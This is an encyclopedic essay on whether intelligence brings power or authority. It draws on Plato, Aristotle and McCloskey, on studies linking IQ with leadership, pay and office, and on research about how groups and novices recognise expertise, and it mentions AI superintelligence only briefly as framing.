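# "If you're so smart, why don't you have power over me?" Whether superior intelligence brings authority, for people and for AI

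## What the objection says and where it comes from

"If you're so smart, why don't you have power over me?" is a reply to people who argue that superior intelligence brings authority. It means that being cleverer than others neither puts a person in charge of them nor entitles that person to be. Critics use it against government by experts and against proposals to hand decisions to AI. It is also an argument against the prediction that a superintelligence (an AI far better than any human at almost every intellectual task) would take control of human affairs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a version of that argument in a 2026 essay. The wording adapts an American taunt, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?", but the dispute over whether intelligence brings authority is much older.

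Book VI of *The Republic*, Plato's dialogue on justice and the best form of state, contains an early version of the objection. Socrates has argued that cities should put philosophers in charge because only philosophers know how things really are, and his companions have agreed to every step. Adeimantus then objects that nobody can answer these arguments, but they don't convince people either. Listeners feel that Socrates has exploited their lack of practice and led them a little further astray with each question, until they are like weak draughts players with no piece left to move, "and yet all the time they are in the right". They can see for themselves that most people who carry on with philosophy into adult life turn into oddities or rogues, and that even the best of them are no use to their city, so they are unwilling to put philosophers in charge even though they have lost the argument.

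Socrates surprises him by agreeing that philosophers are useless, and explains why with a story about a ship. The captain is taller and stronger than anyone in the crew, but he is a little deaf, sees badly and knows little about navigation. The sailors quarrel over the helm. None of them has learned to steer by the stars, but they insist that nobody can teach it and are ready to cut to pieces anyone who disagrees. When the captain prefers somebody else, they kill the rival or throw him overboard. Eventually they drug the captain and take the ship. They call a man who helps them do this a "pilot", and they call the one person aboard who studies the seasons, the winds and the sky a star-gazer and a good-for-nothing. (A note in Paul Shorey's translation of Plato (1930) connects the insult with the charge that Socrates himself was a babbler who watched the heavens.) Socrates blames the navigator's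 uselessness on those who will not use him, and adds that a navigator should not have to beg. He argues that people who need a ruler should go to whoever is able to rule, just as sick people go to the doctor.

### Three readings

The exchange mixes three claims that people still run together when they use the modern taunt.

1. Descriptive: cleverness does not produce rule. The best navigator on the ship commands nobody.
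2. Evidential: your lack of power shows that you are less clever than you claim. If the man really understood navigation, he would be at the helm by now.
3. Normative: being cleverer gives you no right to rule. Even a crew that knew perfectly well who navigated best could refuse to take his orders.

Socrates accepts the descriptive claim and rejects the other two. Other combinations are possible, but the descriptive claim weakens the evidential one, because the more often clever people end up without power, the less we can infer about someone's cleverness from their lack of it. A speaker who complains that fools run everything therefore undermines their own argument if they then dismiss an opponent for not running anything.

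### Intelligence, power and authority

Much of the argument depends on what the words mean. Intelligence here means skill at reasoning, learning and solving problems. Power is the ability to get others to do what one wants, or to get one's way despite their resistance. Authority is a position in which one's directions count as binding, and it is legitimate when the holder has a right to that position. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, while real authority is effective control over what gets decided. On Plato's ship, the drugged captain still has formal authority, but the mutineers have real authority. The navigator has intelligence and training but neither kind of authority.

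Some researchers, particularly in AI, prefer to define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in a wide range of circumstances. Combined with the definition of power, this definition means the descriptive reading cannot be true. A person may have the goal that others obey, and someone who is better at achieving goals of every sort is better at achieving that one. The more intelligent person is therefore the more powerful person, and an adviser whom everybody ignores cannot be brilliant. There is reason to distrust this conclusion because it follows from the definitions alone, without any study of courts or parliaments. We would still need to find out how far skill at reasoning, learning and solving problems helps people get their way, and defining intelligence separately from power leaves that question open.

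### Callicles

Callicles, an ambitious Athenian, makes this switch in Plato's *Gorgias*, written around 380 BC. He tells Socrates that philosophy is good for the young but ruins grown men. He says a man who keeps at it never learns the city's laws, how people talk in business, or human character, and spends his time whispering in a corner with three or four admiring youths. If somebody dragged Socrates off to prison on a false charge, he would stand there dizzy and gaping, and even a worthless accuser could get him sentenced to death. In W. R. M. Lamb's translation (1925), Callicles adds that anyone may box such a man on the ear with impunity, and he advises Socrates to stop refuting people and "acquire the reputation of wisdom". Plato's first readers knew that an Athenian jury had sentenced the real Socrates to death about twenty years earlier.

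Callicles taunts philosophers for losing in court and argues that an art which leaves its master helpless can hardly be wisdom. He also holds that by nature the superior ought to rule the inferior and have more than they do. Socrates asks who the superior are, and Callicles says they are the stronger. Socrates replies that the many are together stronger than the one, so their laws are the laws of the superior, and the many say that justice is equality. Callicles objects in disgust that he never meant a rabble could make law just by being physically strong. He says he means the wiser, and he agrees that one wise man may be superior to ten thousand fools and ought to rule them.

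Socrates then imagines a company with a common store of food and one physician, who is wiser than the rest about food. The physician may well have the job of distributing it, but nobody thinks he should eat the most, and if he has the weakest constitution he will get the smallest share. Similarly, the best weaver does not get the biggest coat, a comparison that greatly irritates Callicles. In these examples, knowing best gives someone a task but is no reason for him to have more than his neighbours. When Socrates presses him again, Callicles defines the superior as men who understand the administration of a state and who are also brave and "able to carry out their designs".

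That last phrase redefines "wiser." Callicles wants to say that the wise should rule and also that the philosopher, whose cleverness he has just praised, is a laughing-stock. He can hold both views only if people who cannot get things done don't count as properly wise. This makes success part of what "wiser" means, so the claim that the wiser come out on top is now true by definition and no longer describes the world. Socrates fairly complains that Callicles never says the same thing twice about the same subject.

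Socrates admits that in Athens anything might happen to anyone, himself included, and compares himself to a doctor on trial before a jury of children. In Lamb's translation, the prosecutor reminds the children that the doctor cuts them, burns them, starves them and makes them drink bitter things, while the prosecutor used to feed them treats. If the doctor told the truth, that he did it all for their health, the jury would shout him down. His medicine is good, but he has no way to show this to the jury, and more medical knowledge would not give him one.

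### Thales and the American Question

Another answer to the taunt is that the wise could have what they are mocked for lacking if they wanted it. In the first book of the *Politics*, Aristotle tells a story about Thales of Miletus, whose neighbours said his poverty proved that philosophy was useless. While it was still winter, Thales worked out from the stars that the next olive harvest would be large. He used the little money he had to put down deposits on all the olive presses in Miletus and on Chios, which he got at a low price because nobody bid against him. At harvest everybody needed a press at once, and he rented them out at whatever price he liked. People took the story to show that philosophers can easily be rich but have other ambitions.

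Aristotle suspects that people told the story about Thales because he was known for his wisdom, and notes that the trick is just a monopoly, which anyone can use. He then describes a Sicilian who bought up all the iron from the mines and sold it at a gain of 200 per cent. Dionysius, the ruler of Syracuse, thought this discovery harmed his own interests, so he let the man keep his money but made him leave the city. The Sicilian had shown that he could get rich, but he had not gained any power over Dionysius.

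The economist Deirdre McCloskey gave the modern version of the taunt its fullest treatment in *If You're So Smart* (1990), a book about how economists persuade. She calls "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" the American Question. She puts it to her own profession because the public treats economists as soothsayers and some of them accept the role, telling reporters and party guests what will happen to interest rates or the price of corn.

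McCloskey's essay *Voodoo Economics* (1991), another version of which appears in the book, uses corn prices as an example. An economist who knows next month's price better than the market does can make $500 by buying or selling corn futures, contracts that fix today the price of a later delivery. By borrowing against a house, the economist can turn that into $500,000, then $500 million. Yet the economist does not trade and is not rich. McCloskey writes, "It follows by strict implication that he is not so smart." This inference also requires that the knowledge, if real, would bring in money and that anyone who could have the money would take it.

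McCloskey answers some of the excuses economists give for not being rich. One is that an economist has no capital to start with, but a group of economists should be able to raise some. In the early 1970s, a group of famous economists at Stanford and Chicago felt sure that interest rates, which had reached 6 or 7 per cent and seemed shockingly high at the time, had to fall, so bond prices had to rise. Their bankers would not lend them money for the bet. Rates rose, and the economists lost money on the bonds they had bought. The journalist Peter Coy, in *If Economists Are So Smart, Why Ain't They Rich?*, reports McCloskey's memory of Milton Friedman telling her in those years that rates of 6 per cent were bound to fall, shortly before they went to 10. Another excuse is that some forecasters did get rich. The best known is Otto Eckstein, whose firm Data Resources had revenues of $84 million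 in 1984. But McCloskey observes in *The Art of Forecasting* (1992) that the firm made its money by selling its forecasts of prices and interest rates to customers, not by speculating on them.

McCloskey's objection applied to economic policy as well as stock tips. In the 1960s economists claimed they could fine-tune the economy, adjusting money and taxes in detail to head off an approaching depression. McCloskey argues that engineering something requires being able to predict it, and that anyone who could see a depression coming could make a fortune from it. This turns a jibe about money into an objection to letting experts run things, and others have taken it further. In the Foundation for Economic Education's *Book Review* (1991), Professor Shannon, an economist at Clemson University, asks why planners, if they were so smart, had not made their countries rich. He holds that the collapse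 of Communism in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union confirms McCloskey's low opinion of such schemes.

The economics blog Cafe Hayek applies the question to politicians of both American parties, including Elizabeth Warren and Marco Rubio. It says none of them has become even modestly wealthy in the market, and questions why anyone should trust them to direct other people's spending.

### When a lack of riches or power is evidence

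That use extends the argument beyond the cases that support it. McCloskey herself limits it to profitable forecasts, and says that a forecast of quantities, rather than prices, normally earns nothing. In a later restatement, she calls the question fair for anyone who claims to know a future price or an event that people can speculate on, such as the Kentucky Derby or the date of the next recession. A senator who claims to know that date is open to the question, but one who claims that a clean-air law would save lives is not, because she can't make money in a market by being right.

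Some claims fall in between, because they would make money only after a lot of work. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021) disagrees with the economist David Henderson, who thinks the question is an inappropriate reply to academics who claim to have spotted large profit opportunities but do not act on them. Its defence of the question has some merit, but acting on a claim about a labour market may mean founding and managing a firm, and a scholar can be right about the opportunity and bad at both.

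A person who has the knowledge must also want the money. Coy remarks that nobody asks Trappist monks why they aren't rich, and that many economists choose to work in universities and government, where they won't get very rich. Thales gave the same answer after making money once to show he could, but the answer is easy to abuse, since anyone can claim to despise a prize they could not win. A bet is a less demanding test than making a fortune. *The Art of Forecasting*, a 1994 reply to McCloskey under her own title, offers her bets on raw materials five years ahead at odds of 51 to 49, slightly against the forecaster, on the ground that an even-money bet would be no evidence of confidence.

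David Gordon, reviewing *If You're So Smart* (1991), objects that some successful predictors may keep their methods to themselves. The American Question applies only to people who announce what they know, so it can discredit a tipster without showing that nobody can predict.

Not being rich is evidence against a claim to knowledge only to the extent that it is less common among people who have the knowledge than among people who don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98 in 100 people with no special insight into corn prices never get rich, while only 10 in 100 of those who have the insight and want money never do. A forecaster is then nearly ten times as likely not to get rich without the insight as with it. For a scholar of Athenian law, the two figures might be 98 and 97, so not being rich would be almost no evidence against the scholar's expertise.

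The inference is weaker still when it concerns power rather than riches. A trader in a futures market profits by being right, without having to explain anything or be liked. Thales did well because nobody else was bidding. Power depends on what other people do, so the navigator can be right about every star and gain nothing until the sailors act on what he knows. His failure to command them is therefore poor evidence about his navigation, though it would be much better evidence against a man who claimed to be a master of persuasion.

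### From intelligence to power

For the navigator's knowledge to end in legitimate command, several things have to happen, roughly in this order.

1. Recognition. The crew must be able to tell that he knows more than they do. Plato's sailors deny that there is anything to know.
2. Trust. They must also believe that he will use what he knows for their good. A child may grant that the doctor understands bodies and still think the doctor is out to hurt him.
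3. Allies. Enough of them must back him against those who stand to lose by his promotion. Callicles complains that the weak majority, acting together, tame the strongest men like young lions.
4. Accepted rank. They must go on treating his directions as binding when they disagree with him. Adeimantus's listeners could not fault the argument and resented it all the same.
5. Right. He must be entitled to the position, and not merely hold it.

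A failure at any of the first four steps can leave the navigator without command, though force can sometimes replace recognition and trust, as it did for the mutineers. The right to command is a different kind of step, because the mutineers steer the ship without it and a navigator could have it without ever steering. Inferring that right directly from the fact that he knows best commits what the political philosopher David Estlund named the expert/boss fallacy.

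## How closely intelligence and power go together among people

Plato's ship is an invented case, so it can't settle the descriptive claim that cleverness does not produce rule. Stories about neglected geniuses or brilliant rulers can't show how often clever people end up in charge either. To find that out, researchers have to test many people's intelligence and see where they stand in life. In the studies below, psychologists and economists measured things that tend to go with power rather than power itself: whether colleagues see someone as a good leader, how much the person earns, and whether they hold high office. These don't always go together. A mayor may direct thousands of employees yet earn less than a surgeon who commands nobody outside the operating theatre.

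### Leadership

*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 independent samples from 96 sources and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, which rose to 0.27 after correction for range restriction. (A correlation of 0 means that two things have no straight-line relation, and 1 means that they rise together in a perfect straight line.) Range restriction occurs when the people studied have already been picked partly for their ability, for example by an employer or a college. They differ less in ability than people in general do, which makes ability look less important than it is.

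A correlation of 0.27 is real but weak. If intelligence and leadership both follow a bell curve, the cleverer of two people picked at random will also be the higher-ranked leader about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Intelligence accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in leadership. Cleverness therefore makes some difference, at least to leadership, but a great many clever people must still be following someone less clever.

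Even 0.27 may be an overestimate. Judge, Colbert and Ilies found stronger correlations in studies that used other people's impressions of someone's intelligence than in studies that used a written test. People may follow those who seem clever, or they may assume that their leaders are clever. The correlation between tested intelligence and ratings of a leader's performance was only 0.17 in the meta-analysis, as Antonakis, House and Simonton note in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017).

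### Why followers may prefer a leader only somewhat cleverer than they are

A correlation describes a straight line, on which each extra point of IQ helps as much as the last. In 1985, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued from simple assumptions that the line should curve.

Suppose people accept as their leader anyone who solves problems better than they do. On an IQ scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 16, someone at 100 outscores half the population, someone at 116 outscores 84 per cent, and someone at 132 outscores 98 per cent. A higher IQ would then never reduce the number of people willing to follow someone, but the gains would shrink, from 34 per cent of the population between 100 and 116 to 14 per cent between 116 and 132.

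Simonton then drops the assumption that everyone can understand the leader. Very clever people propose solutions that are harder to follow, speak in a more complicated way and can seem too cerebral to belong to the group. He assumes that a leader can win over only people who score lower, and by no more than about one standard deviation, or 16 points. Because most people are near the middle of the bell curve, this group is largest for a leader with an IQ of 108.

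A leader also has rivals. Anyone cleverer can pick holes in the leader's proposals, and at 108 nearly a third of the population is cleverer. Simonton therefore subtracts the share of people who could criticise the leader from the share who could follow. If the leader is *z* standard deviations above the mean and Φ(*z*) is the share of people below that point, the difference is

[Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)].

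This is largest when *z* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.19, which is an IQ of 119. The rounded figures below show how quickly the advantage disappears above that.

| Leader's IQ | Can follow the leader | Cleverer than the leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16% |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7% |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19% |
| 132 | 14% | 2% | 11% |
| 148 | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |

Someone at 148 has almost no superiors and almost no followers either.

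Simonton finally replaces the general population with the group that the person leads. Members of a parliament have a higher average IQ than members of a street gang, so the best IQ for their leader is higher too. For a group that averages 110, it is about 129. The gap between the group's average and the best IQ for its leader narrows to about half a standard deviation if members care mainly about how the leader treats them, and widens if they care mainly about getting a job done.

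Simonton's argument depends heavily on the assumption that clever leaders do not simplify what they say. He reasons that followers might find simpler language condescending, and the leader's equals might take it for a lack of sophistication. If a leader could explain things simply without offending anyone, comprehension would no longer be a limit, and more intelligence would always help.

Nobody tested the theory directly for three decades, until Antonakis, Simonton and a third researcher studied 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. About eight people rated each manager anonymously, mostly subordinates, along with peers and the manager's own boss. The companies' personnel offices supplied the raters' names so that managers couldn't choose their friends. The questions covered behaviour that people associate with good leadership, such as inspiring others, setting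 a strategy and helping subordinates reach their goals. The managers also took a twelve-minute intelligence test, and the researchers allowed for differences in personality, sex, age, company, country and year.

Ratings rose steeply with IQ at first, levelled off at about 120 and then fell. The theory had predicted a peak at 124, assuming that the managers' subordinates had an average IQ of about 106. The difference between 120 and 124 is small enough to be chance. Beyond what the managers' other traits explained, a straight line accounted for about half of one per cent of the differences in ratings. Allowing the line to bend added more than 3 per cent, so a researcher who tested only for a straight line would have concluded that IQ hardly mattered.

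However, the falling part of the curve depends on very few people. The researchers could not always fit in the intelligence test, and they had complete data for only 171 of the 379 managers. Judging from the average and spread of their scores, fewer than forty of these managers were above the peak, and perhaps ten to fifteen were above an IQ of 128, the level past which the decline was clear (Fradera, 2017, *Very intelligent people make less effective leaders*). The researchers had also expected raters to see more bad habits in the cleverest managers, such as leaving subordinates to fend for themselves, but they found no sign of this.

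These ratings also measure how leaders seem rather than how well they lead. Antonakis and colleagues illustrate the difference with data on American presidents. Simonton's estimates of the presidents' intelligence correlate at 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance, yet the brightest presidents entered office with the narrowest margins of victory. They quote Gibb, an earlier writer on leadership, who wrote in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". The presidential figures need some caution, since nobody gave these men an IQ test and a president's reputation may have influenced both the estimate and the rating. Still, they fit the idea that intelligence can help someone do a job more than it helps them get it.

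### Pay

Sweden and Finland long required nearly all young men to report for military service and tested their reasoning when they did, so researchers can compare the scores of whole generations of men with their later earnings. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) did this for 59,000 Swedish men in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a score that about one man in six would beat. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the average for the top 2 to 3 per cent (Linköping University, 2023). The pattern for occupational prestige was similar but weaker.

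Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected something like this, reasoning that at the top, family background and early success, which tends to bring further success, would matter more than ability. Bol told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck probably also plays a major role. The test data included none of this, so it is an interpretation of the levelling-off that still needs evidence.

The levelling-off is in dispute. The economist Marko Terviö replied to the Swedish study by Keuschnigg and colleagues with a short draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), using Finnish test scores for 476,000 men. Like the Swedish study, it measured earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. The two studies' graphs look almost the same for the bottom nine-tenths of earners, but in the top tenth the Swedish curve goes flat while the Finnish one gets steeper all the way up. Among the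 men in Finland's top 1 per cent of earners, 29 per cent scored in the highest of the test's nine bands. In Sweden, the share of men in that band falls steeply near the very top of the pay scale.

Terviö could not explain the difference. He suggests that the two countries may separate wages from capital income differently, which would matter most for the rich. Men who were going to earn a lot might also have put less effort into the Swedish test, taken before service began, than into the Finnish one, taken in the first weeks of service. He called his draft very preliminary. The statistics office had also replaced every wage in the top 1 per cent of his data with a single figure, but this should have made the Finnish curve flatter, so it can't explain the steepness. Until someone finds the cause, it is unsafe to treat the Swedish plateau as a general fact about high earners.

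Even in Finland, the top 1 per cent of earners averaged only the 80th percentile on the test, so very high pay is weak evidence of exceptional intelligence in either country.

Both of these comparisons sort men by pay and then look at their ability. The descriptive question is what clever people go on to get, and the answer can be different. If there are many ways to get rich without special ability, the average ability of the rich may level off even though more ability always raises a person's expected pay. Terviö also sorted the Finnish men by test score, and found that pay rose with ability across the whole range and faster near the top. Men in the top 1 per cent for ability had wages in the country's top 1 per cent in about 11 per cent of the years between the ages of 35 and 45. That is far above the rate for wage earners as a whole, but in roughly nine years out of ten the ablest men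 were not among the best paid.

### Office

Holding office is closer to power than pay is, because a chief executive or a mayor makes decisions that other people have to live with. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, compared about 26,000 men who ran Swedish companies between 2004 and 2010 with 1.3 million men born in the same years. It used scores the army had recorded when the men were 18. Hardly any of them had led anything by that age, so running a company could not have raised their scores.

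The median chief executive of a large company (assets of more than 10 billion kronor, or about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83 per cent of men on the test of reasoning. He stood out more in an army psychologist's rating of qualities such as initiative, persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility, where he scored above 92 per cent of men. He was also taller than 74 per cent. When the researchers used these traits to predict who would become a chief executive, the psychologist's rating had 58 per cent of the weight, reasoning 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. By these weights, an extra centimetre of height raised a man's predicted chance of becoming a chief executive nearly as much as an extra point of IQ.

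Fewer than one in five of these large-company heads were in the top 5 per cent for reasoning. Adams and colleagues cite a higher American figure, an estimate that 38.6 per cent of Fortune 500 chief executives attended a college whose entry scores probably put them in the top 1 per cent for ability. But that figure is inferred from the college, and colleges admit people for reasons other than ability too. The American companies are also larger on average.

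Some men came to run companies by a route that demands less ability. An heir, for example, does not have to persuade a board that he is the best candidate. Heads of family firms who had founded the company or inherited their place in it scored about half a standard deviation lower on reasoning than heads of companies that no family controlled.

More than 60,000 men in the Swedish data had a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company. One explanation for why they didn't run one is that they didn't want to. Knüpfer and his colleagues suggested to Science Norway that many of the cleverest people may think the pressure and uncertainty are not worth the money. This must be true of some of the doctors and academics among them. Yet about 18,000 of these men had chosen careers in management, and 3,610 of those were already running smaller companies, so Adams and colleagues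 conclude that preferences alone can't be the explanation. There were also too few posts. The study's figures imply about 145 heads of large companies, so even if boards had appointed only from these 18,000 managers, more than 99 per cent would have missed out.

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compared the ability of Swedish politicians using the army's scores for men born between 1951 and 1980. Average ability rose from unsuccessful candidates to elected local councillors, then to mayors and then to members of parliament. Economists have given a reason to expect the opposite, which is that able people usually have better careers to give up and so should be less keen to stand for office. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament about 0.84. That is a clear advantage, though about a fifth of Swedish men would still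 outscore the average member of parliament.

Dal Bó and colleagues report that Swedes commonly see a mayor as more powerful than an ordinary member of parliament, since municipalities run the schools, child care and care of the elderly and spend about a quarter of the country's GDP. Yet mayors scored lower than members of parliament on the army's reasoning test. Doctors scored higher than any group of politicians, and so did academic economists and political scientists, who came next after the doctors. But the economists and political scientists were near the bottom in the psychologists' rating of leadership.

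Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their siblings to check whether the politicians owed their success to family background, since clever children often come from well-off families. The gap in reasoning between elected politicians and their siblings was 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the population, so family background cannot account for most of the larger gap. The comparison does not prove that ability got them elected, because siblings also differ in ambition, health and schooling, and any of these could raise both a test score and a person's chances in politics. It is also uncertain what the ability was useful for. Swedish parties rank the candidates on their lists and voters rarely change the order, so the politicians had to impress party colleagues before they faced the public.

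### The cleverest person in a million

If ability and power are jointly normal, each follows a bell curve and the relation between them is a straight line with random scatter around it. A person's expected power is then the correlation multiplied by the person's ability, with both measured in standard deviations from the mean. Someone who is one in a million in ability is 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. With the correlation of 0.27 from the studies of leadership, that person's expected power is 0.27 × 4.75, or about 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, which is roughly the edge of the top tenth. With the lower correlation of 0.17, it is roughly the edge of the top fifth.

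People of the same ability differ in power almost as much as the whole population does, with a spread of √(1 − 0.27²), or 0.96 standard deviations. For someone whose intelligence is one in a million to be one in a million in power as well, they would have to be about 3.6 of these smaller units above the power expected for their ability. The chance of that is about 1 in 6,300, compared with one in a million for a person picked at random, so exceptional ability makes supreme power about 160 times more likely. Intelligence can therefore help everyone who has it, even though the most intelligent people almost never become the most powerful.

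The same correlation, 0.27, can be used to estimate ability from power. The most powerful person in a city of a million adults would be expected to be only 1.28 standard deviations above the mean in ability, and about 100,000 people in the city would be cleverer. Swedish business data provide a rough check. The 145 or so heads of large companies make up about one in 9,000 of the men in the data, so if we rank men by the size of company they run, these heads are around 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by 0.27 predicts that they should score above 84 per cent of men in reasoning, and the median head actually scored above 83 per cent. Some of that agreement must be luck, because the correlation comes from studies of other kinds of leadership.

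Nobody has observed what happens at 4.75 standard deviations, so the calculation extends a line far past the data. The Swedish army's test puts the top 4 per cent of men in one band, so it can't distinguish a man who is one in twenty-five from a man who is one in a million. The real figure for the cleverest person would be lower than 1.28 if Simonton is right about followers, and higher if power behaves like pay in Finland. Whether the line tells us anything about minds far beyond the human range is a separate question.

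Power is also distributed much more unequally than traits that follow a bell curve, such as height. A man in the top tenth for height is noticeably tall. But Sweden, with over nine million people, has only 13,000 seats on municipal councils, 349 members of parliament and 290 mayors, so someone who only just made the top tenth in a ranking by public office would hold none of these posts. They might be in charge of a few colleagues at work. When so few positions carry most of the power, great ability helps mainly by raising a small chance of getting one of them.

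## Recognising and trusting someone who knows better

Able people can rarely take a position of power without other people's consent. Boards appoint chief executives, party colleagues rank candidates, and a crew has to let somebody steer. The first two steps from intelligence to command are being recognised as able and being trusted, and a person can achieve one without the other. A patient may be sure that her surgeon is brilliant but suspect that he recommends operations for the fees. She may also trust her brother completely while knowing that he understands nothing about surgery.

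### When one person can convince a group

With some problems, it is easy to see who is right. If five people are trying to open a combination lock and one of them finds the number, the lock opens, and the others can tell she is right without judging her intelligence. At the other extreme, a committee that awards a prize for the best painting has no correct answer to find. Demonstrability is how well someone with a correct answer can show that it is correct to people who did not find it. The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, argued that demonstrability depends on four conditions.

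1. The group agrees on a system of ideas for solving the problem, such as algebra.
2. There is enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. Members who cannot solve it know enough to recognise a correct solution when somebody proposes one.
4. Members who can solve it have the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

Plato's navigator fails the first condition because the sailors deny that there is an art of navigation. The doctor on trial before children fails the third and fourth because the jurors know no medicine and shout him down before he can teach them.

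On problems that meet all four conditions, psychologists find a pattern they call "truth wins", in which the group adopts the answer of a member who has understood the problem, even if she is the only one defending it. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) tested this with a short puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is not married, then Paul, who is, is looking at her. Most people wrongly answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

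Students in Neuchâtel first tried the puzzle alone, and 22 per cent solved it. After discussing it in groups of three to five, 63 per cent gave the right answer. Eleven of the 22 groups in the analysis had at least one member who had solved it alone, and all eleven adopted that member's answer. In five of these groups, one person convinced all the others, who had agreed on a wrong answer.

The students could have been following whoever sounded most certain, so Trouche and colleagues also gave the puzzle to people online and showed them only a printed argument against their answer. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 changed their minds, and 62 of those could then explain the right answer. None of the 19 people who had solved the puzzle abandoned their answer. In a further test, the researchers changed the question so that the same argument no longer worked, and it misled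 only one of 26 people.

Trouche and colleagues left one group out of the analysis because it did not adopt the right answer even though one of its members had it. Its members argued that "married" and "not married" may not cover everybody, since a widower or a person in a civil union does not clearly belong in either. They understood the logic but did not accept the terms of the problem, so the first condition failed. Political arguments often fail in the same way. Two people may reason correctly about a tax and never agree, because one is asking whether it is efficient and the other whether it is fair.

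Equally able groups can differ greatly in how often they solve a problem, depending on how easily the right answer can be demonstrated. Suppose that each person has a 22 per cent chance of solving a problem alone and that people work in groups of four. If one correct member is enough to convince the rest, 63 per cent of the groups will get it right. If it takes two correct members, 21 per cent will, and if it takes three, fewer than 4 per cent will.

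On the many problems that fall between a logic puzzle and a matter of taste, a group may not reason as well as its best member. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, asked people to work out a hidden rule from examples, either in groups of four or alone. The groups found correct rules about as often as the second-best of four people working alone, but were as good as the best of the four at avoiding rules that the examples contradicted. The series 2, 4, 8 illustrates a plausible reason for the difference. Anyone can show that "odd numbers" is wrong, but "even numbers" and "each number is double the last" both fit, so a member who has found the right rule cannot yet prove it and will probably need an ally. Collins, in *Group deliberation*, cites a 1982 review of fifty years of research, which also found that group judgments were typically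 about as accurate as those of the second-best member.

A very hard problem can still be highly demonstrable if its answer is easy enough to check. A mathematician may spend years on a proof that her colleagues can verify in weeks. Advice about interest rates is much harder to verify, because economists disagree about which model to use, the figures are incomplete and most voters could not follow the argument. Greater intelligence therefore helps someone win recognition mainly where other people can test the results. Where they can't, being further ahead may even hurt, because fewer people meet the third condition. In Simonton's model, likewise, followers cannot understand a leader much cleverer than themselves.

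The fourth condition includes the motivation of the person explaining, but listeners have motives too. Nate Meikle, a business professor who studied organisational teams, points out that a team member may care more about pleasing the boss than about getting the right answer (quoted in Niccum, 2022, *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*).

### How a novice can choose between experts

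People who cannot check an answer may still be able to judge the person who gives it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could reasonably do this when two experts disagree. He defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject, far more than most people have, and the skill to use them to answer new questions. Someone can have a reputation for expertise without having either. A physicist can judge another physicist by what she already knows, but a novice has no opinions on the subject, or none that she trusts enough to settle the dispute.

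Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

The novice has trouble judging the arguments themselves because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she cannot tell whether they are true. She may still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert has a rebuttal for every point and the other never manages to answer, this is some evidence that the first knows more. Quick, smooth replies may also suggest that an expert has thought about the objections before. But Goldman warns that practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression without having the knowledge.

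Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reached their conclusions separately. Suppose an expert would accept a certain claim 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. Learning that she accepts it multiplies the odds that it is true by four. If a second, equally reliable expert investigates separately and also accepts it, the odds are multiplied by four again, for a total of sixteen. But if the second expert simply believes whatever the first one believes, he would agree with her whether she was right or wrong, so his agreement doesn't change the odds, and neither would that of a thousand more followers.

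Goldman shows that the same is true of a less devoted follower. Write X(H) for the first expert's belief in a claim H, and Y(H) for the second expert's. The second opinion is extra evidence for H only if

P(Y(H) | X(H) and H is true) > P(Y(H) | X(H) and H is false).

A second expert's agreement with the first adds evidence only if it is more likely when the first is right than when she is wrong. Someone who agrees with her 80 per cent of the time whether she is right or wrong adds nothing. Goldman therefore thinks a novice should not always side with the larger camp. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not advise the novice to believe the creationists, since he thinks they rely more on their leaders' opinions than evolutionary scientists do.

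Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that opinions can count even when they are not independent, and that Goldman's formal argument needs an assumption he is not entitled to make. Followers do seem to be evidence in at least one kind of case. If a novice knows nothing about a teacher, and many people chose that teacher after comparing several, their choice is a reason to think the teacher reliable, even if they now repeat everything the teacher says. But the novice would need to know how they chose, which may be no easier to find out than which expert is right.

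Credentials have a similar weakness, because they report the approval of other experts. A degree in astrology certifies that astrologers were satisfied.

Evidence of bias is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A patient can see why that matters without knowing any pharmacology. Bias is much harder to detect when a whole field shares it, for example because everyone in the field benefits from exaggerating its results to outsiders. The experts whom a novice might ask for a second opinion are then biased too.

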